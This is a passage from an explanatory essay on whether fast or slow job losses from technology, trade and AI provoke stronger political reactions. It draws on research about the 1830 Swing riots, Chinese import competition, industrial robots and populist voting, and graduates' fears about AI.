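A quick transition is therefore easiest to defend when only a few occupations are shrinking, unemployment is low and the growing occupations use similar skills. Young people who would earlier have become telephone operators had roughly these conditions in the 1920s. If AI reduced many kinds of office work in the same few years, a slower decline would allow more of the reduction to happen through retirements and voluntary departures, and fewer people would compete for each opening. This would most help established workers in occupations that people seldom leave, and would help least in occupations where most workers move on within a few years anyway.

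## Working out what speed does to politics

Job losses have changed how people vote and, in England in 1830, helped cause widespread riots. The evidence is mixed on whether a fast decline in an occupation provokes a stronger reaction than a slow one. A fast decline might do so because it forces out more of its established workers, and the 1830 riots did follow a sudden loss of work in many villages. But the radical right has also gained support among people whose occupations shrank slowly and who kept their jobs.

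### How losing work can affect politics

Lost income is the most obvious reason for a political reaction. People who lose pay may vote against the government or want more generous unemployment benefits. Speed matters because a faster decline in an occupation leaves workers less time to retire or retrain, so employers lay off more people.

People can also react before they lose any money. A bookkeeper with a secure job may feel that people respect the work less than they used to, or fear that the job will disappear before she retires. Rapid decline makes that fear more urgent. It also threatens many people at once, so they can organize more easily.

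When a large employer closes, the local decline also affects people who never worked there. Shops lose customers and the town collects less tax, so residents compete for less public money. A town has a better chance of replacing jobs that disappear over twenty years than jobs that all disappear in one year.

The result also depends on whom people blame. Gallego and Kurer's (2022) review of research on how technology at work affects politics, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, gives three reasons why workers might blame trade or immigration for losses that technology caused. Technological change is complex and hard to see, people readily believe that outsiders are at fault, and politicians often gain more by campaigning against outsiders than against machines. Sudden losses could make the cause plainer. Few support workers would blame immigrants if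 their company dismissed all of them a month after installing an AI system.

But workers don't always overlook technology. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35 percent gave technology as a reason, slightly more than the 32 percent who named jobs going overseas.

Slow decline may cause more lasting resentment than a sudden shock. After a shock, some of the people it hurt find other work, move away or retire. A slow decline can keep people in an occupation with fading prospects for most of their careers, and there is no single event for a government to respond to.

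### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Around 1800, English farm laborers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand, which provided up to half of their income for the season. A horse-powered threshing machine let one person do the work of about five, and a water-powered one let one person do the work of ten. In August 1830, riots broke out in Kent. Over the next two years, more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials took place across 45 counties. They became known as the Swing riots after "Captain Swing," the invented name on many of the protesters' threatening letters. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

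Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent in those without.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil rather than heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, but they had not had more unrest before 1830. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

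The evidence is weaker on how many riots threshing machines caused. The soil comparison gives 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots per machine, while the simple comparison gives less than 0.4. Multiplying the higher estimate by the roughly 600 machines in the data gives at least 3,800 riots, well above the roughly 3,000 that took place. Part of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from machines missing from the data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 11 percent of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

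Machines were not the only cause. Voth told the American Economic Association that the unrest was like a wildfire, in that someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry. The harvest had been poor, news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived, and landowners had enclosed common land where laborers once kept animals. The link between machines and riots was stronger where more land had been enclosed. The link was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those farther away, which suggests that people were less likely to riot when they could leave for other work.

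Caprettini and Voth describe the change as rapid and contrast it with the gradual decline of telephone operators and secretaries. Across England as a whole, it was not especially fast. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it slowly until it became cheaper and more reliable after 1810. But a laborer could lose most of his winter earnings in the year a local farmer bought one. Protest may depend on how fast the change happens in a single village, which national adoption figures don't show.

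The riots may also have slowed the technology. A working-paper version, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, although the published article's abstract omits this. If the finding is right, past change was slow partly because workers resisted it, and anyone who expects AI to spread equally slowly is assuming some resistance to AI too.

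### Chinese imports and American elections

The growth of imports from China was a faster shock. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared the politics of American areas whose industries faced more competition from these imports with the politics of areas that faced less. Like the earlier research on jobs, it used only the part of the increase in imports that came from China's growing ability to export.

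Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican rose by 13.2 percentage points more in a congressional district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Most of the corresponding drop was in the chance of electing a moderate Democrat. The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard.

The direction of the shift depended on a county's racial makeup. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, exposure added 21.5 percentage points to a liberal Democrat's chance of winning, and this gain again came mostly from moderate Democrats. People in exposed areas also watched more Fox News, and a growing share of campaign donations there came from donors on the strong left and strong right. Autor and colleagues suggest that economic losses may strengthen people's identification with their own racial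 or social group, or increase competition between groups for public money.

These changes in who won came from much smaller shifts in votes. Between 2000 and 2016, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about 1 percentage point more in the more exposed counties. In congressional elections, the effect on the Republican vote was small and in some years negative, but the party gained votes in competitive districts, where extra votes could change the winner. The evidence also conflicts for earlier years. Che and colleagues, whose work Autor and colleagues discuss, found that exposure seemed to hurt Republican candidates in presidential elections from 1992 to 2008.

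The political effects outlasted the surge in imports. Growth in China's exports slowed sharply after 2010, but in 2016 the exposed counties still showed a shift toward the Republican candidate. But employment in those counties had not recovered, so voters may have been reacting more to the continuing shortage of jobs than to how suddenly the jobs had disappeared.

### Robots and the vote

Industrial robots spread more gradually and remained rare, at about 1.7 per thousand American workers in 2015. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) used each area's mix of industries to estimate how much robots had spread there between 2011 and 2015. It compared this estimated exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. The table shows how much more that share rose in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

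| Method | Extra rise in Republican share (points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustments | 1.3 |
| Adjusted for population, industry, Chinese imports and state | 0.4 |
| Same adjustments, with exposure predicted from each area's industries in 1980 | 0.9 |

The third method reduces the influence of recent local events that might have affected both robot adoption and voting. Another version, which used robot adoption in Europe, was too imprecise to be informative with all the adjustments included.

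Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 election if exposure to robots had grown 95 percent less. That result depends on her winning Pennsylvania by 0.01 percent of the vote, a margin far too small for such a calculation to establish. The wider finding also depends heavily on one industry. According to Gallego and Kurer, car manufacturers use more than 70 percent of the robots in the international data behind this research. Donald Trump barely mentioned technology during the campaign, and places that make cars may have moved toward him for other reasons, including his promises to bring back factory jobs.

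*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) measures how exposed individual people in Europe were to robots. It combines regional employment patterns from before robots spread, how easily machines could do each occupation's work, and the pace of robot adoption in each country and year. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for nativism and traditional cultural views. An earlier paper, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), suggests some possible reasons. More exposed people had a worse view of their economic situation, were less satisfied with democracy and felt they had less influence over politics.

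Economic losses don't have to benefit the right. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspect the right benefited partly because labor unions had declined. Colantone told Bocconi University that automation has one advantage over import competition because companies that adopt robots tend to be successful, so in principle they produce money that governments could use to help the people and regions that lose out.

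### Workers who keep their jobs but lose standing

Routine jobs in offices and factories still account for 25 to 30 percent of employment in rich democracies. Many people who hold them stay until they retire, while employers hire fewer newcomers. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to compare those who stayed in routine work with those who left it by different routes. He found that support for right-wing populist parties came from a sense of falling behind the rest of society, not from unemployment or hardship. Kurer argues that people who lose their jobs are more likely to make economic demands.

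*Who is left behind?* gives a similar result for income. Voting for the populist radical right was linked to falling in the income ranking, which can happen even when a person's pay is rising.

In an earlier version of his study, Kurer reported that support for the populist right faded once people left routine work, whether they moved to something better or worse. This fits the idea that slow decline prolongs resentment by keeping more people in shrinking occupations for longer. A faster decline would push more of them out of their jobs, and they might then care less about lost status and more about unemployment benefits. The speed of decline could therefore change both what people demand and how strongly.

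Thewissen and Rueda also found that people in occupations more vulnerable to automation wanted more redistribution. Busemeyer and colleagues later found that people who feel vulnerable favor direct help, such as unemployment insurance or taxes on robots, and become less enthusiastic about training, which takes longer to help.

Haeusermann (2019), in *Dualization and electoral realignment*, argues that unemployment and insecure work are most common among service workers, who mostly respond by not voting. She attributes the populist right's rise mainly to skilled and routine manufacturing workers, many of whom have fairly secure jobs.

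Technology also creates winners. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, studies British workers of all kinds, including the many skilled employees who gain modestly as workplaces adopt digital technology. Gallego and Kurer's review concludes that such "ordinary winners" outnumber the losers and tend to support the political status quo. The overall political effect therefore depends on the size of both groups. If AI spread faster than people could learn to benefit from it, there might be fewer winners in the early years.

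### Comparing fast and slow declines

Four cases show that the speed of an occupation's decline does not by itself determine whether it causes political trouble.

| Workers | Pace of decline | Other work available | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hand threshers, before 1830 | Abrupt on each farm | Little, except near manufacturing towns | Riots |
| American telephone operators, 1920–1940 | Abrupt in each city | Growing clerical and service work | No comparable unrest |
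| American secretaries and typists, 1990–2024 | Gradual | Growing professional and service work | No comparable unrest, effect on votes unclear |
| Austrian manufacturing workers, 1975–2020 | Gradual, about 1 percent a year | Rising total employment | Far right successful from the mid-1980s |

The decline of telephone operators is the best evidence against a simple effect of speed. Caprettini and Voth class it as gradual, but that is true only for the country as a whole, not in individual cities. However, young women could find other work, and operators were a small part of each city's workforce.

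Farm laborers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, but few of them could vote. The new machines did not create better jobs for them, because horses, women and boys could do the work that remained. Landowners kept the extra profit. American secretaries could vote, and those who lost their jobs could usually claim unemployment benefits. Any of these differences could explain why the laborers rioted and the secretaries did not.

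A slow decline in manufacturing employment doesn't guarantee political calm, as Austria shows. Bekhtiar (2025) reports that manufacturing employment there fell from 16.9 to 10.8 percent of the population over 45 years, while total employment rose from 56.8 to 66.1 percent. The far-right Freedom Party had its first big successes in the mid-1980s, before most of this decline. The early date fits with voters reacting to falling prospects, but it could also mean that the party rose mainly for other reasons.

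### How graduates might respond to AI

The workers in most of these studies had factory or farm jobs and relatively little education. AI threatens more people with degrees, who have usually been less willing to vote for the populist right. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, examined whether fear of losing their jobs changes this, using a survey of about 23,400 people in 27 countries. Among respondents both with and without degrees, about a third thought technology would probably replace their job or reduce their job opportunities within five years.

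Knotz's estimates imply that graduates who felt vulnerable had about 22 percent higher odds of supporting a populist or radical right party than graduates who felt secure. If 15 percent of secure graduates supported such a party, about 18 percent of vulnerable ones would. Vulnerable graduates were also less likely to support left parties, though this result was less clear. Among people without degrees, feeling vulnerable made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the research on robots.

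Vulnerable graduates still had about 20 percent lower odds of supporting the populist right than equally worried people without degrees. The odds were about 50 percent higher in the countryside than in big cities, where much office work takes place. These comparisons suggest that well-educated, urban workers would move in the same direction as factory workers, but from a lower level of support.

The survey can't show that fear caused the change in party support, since people who already distrust the establishment may be more pessimistic about their jobs. It also ended in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so it provides little evidence about reactions to current AI.

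By contrast, more recent evidence from Western Europe, some of it experimental, suggests that people in occupations more exposed to AI tend to support redistribution, the left and the populist right less. Many of them expect AI to make them more productive and raise their pay. Their politics could change if employers cut jobs instead, and rapid layoffs would give them less time to adjust their expectations.

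Graduates can also respond through strikes and lobbying, which could slow AI adoption without much effect on elections. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. They had a strong union, which most office workers lack. Other professionals could lobby for licensing rules that reserve certain work for people, as lawyers and doctors already do.

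Some American lawmakers have so far concentrated on counting the jobs AI eliminates. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers that file notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. That November, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report job losses due to AI. Such reports could lead voters to blame AI more, and trade or immigration less, even if the losses came slowly.

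Job losses from AI would probably be less geographically concentrated than those from Chinese imports, so they would affect voters in more districts. If employers mainly stopped hiring beginners, young graduates who had never held the affected jobs would have the strongest complaint. Research on established workers who fear losing their position is a poor guide to how those graduates would vote.

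### Separating speed from size

None of these studies isolates the effect of speed. Frey and colleagues measure the spread of robots over four years, and Autor and colleagues measure the growth of imports over eight. Because the period is the same for every place within each study, the places with the most change also have the fastest change. The results would look the same whether voters reacted to the number of jobs at risk or to how quickly the risk grew.

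Anelli and colleagues combine the pace of robot adoption with how vulnerable each person's work is in a single measure. Their results therefore don't show whether the same number of robots would have had less effect if they had arrived more slowly. Kurer compares people who took different paths through one gradual decline. His results help explain why slow change can cause resentment, but they don't show whether fast change would cause more.

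Existing data might allow a better test. Among counties that had the same total increase in Chinese imports by 2010, researchers could compare those where most of it came within three years with those where it was spread over the decade. They would need to follow voting for many years afterward, because a fast shock might cause a reaction that is larger at first but fades sooner than the reaction to a slow one. The comparison would still be imperfect, because counties that faced a sudden increase probably made different goods from those that faced a gradual one.
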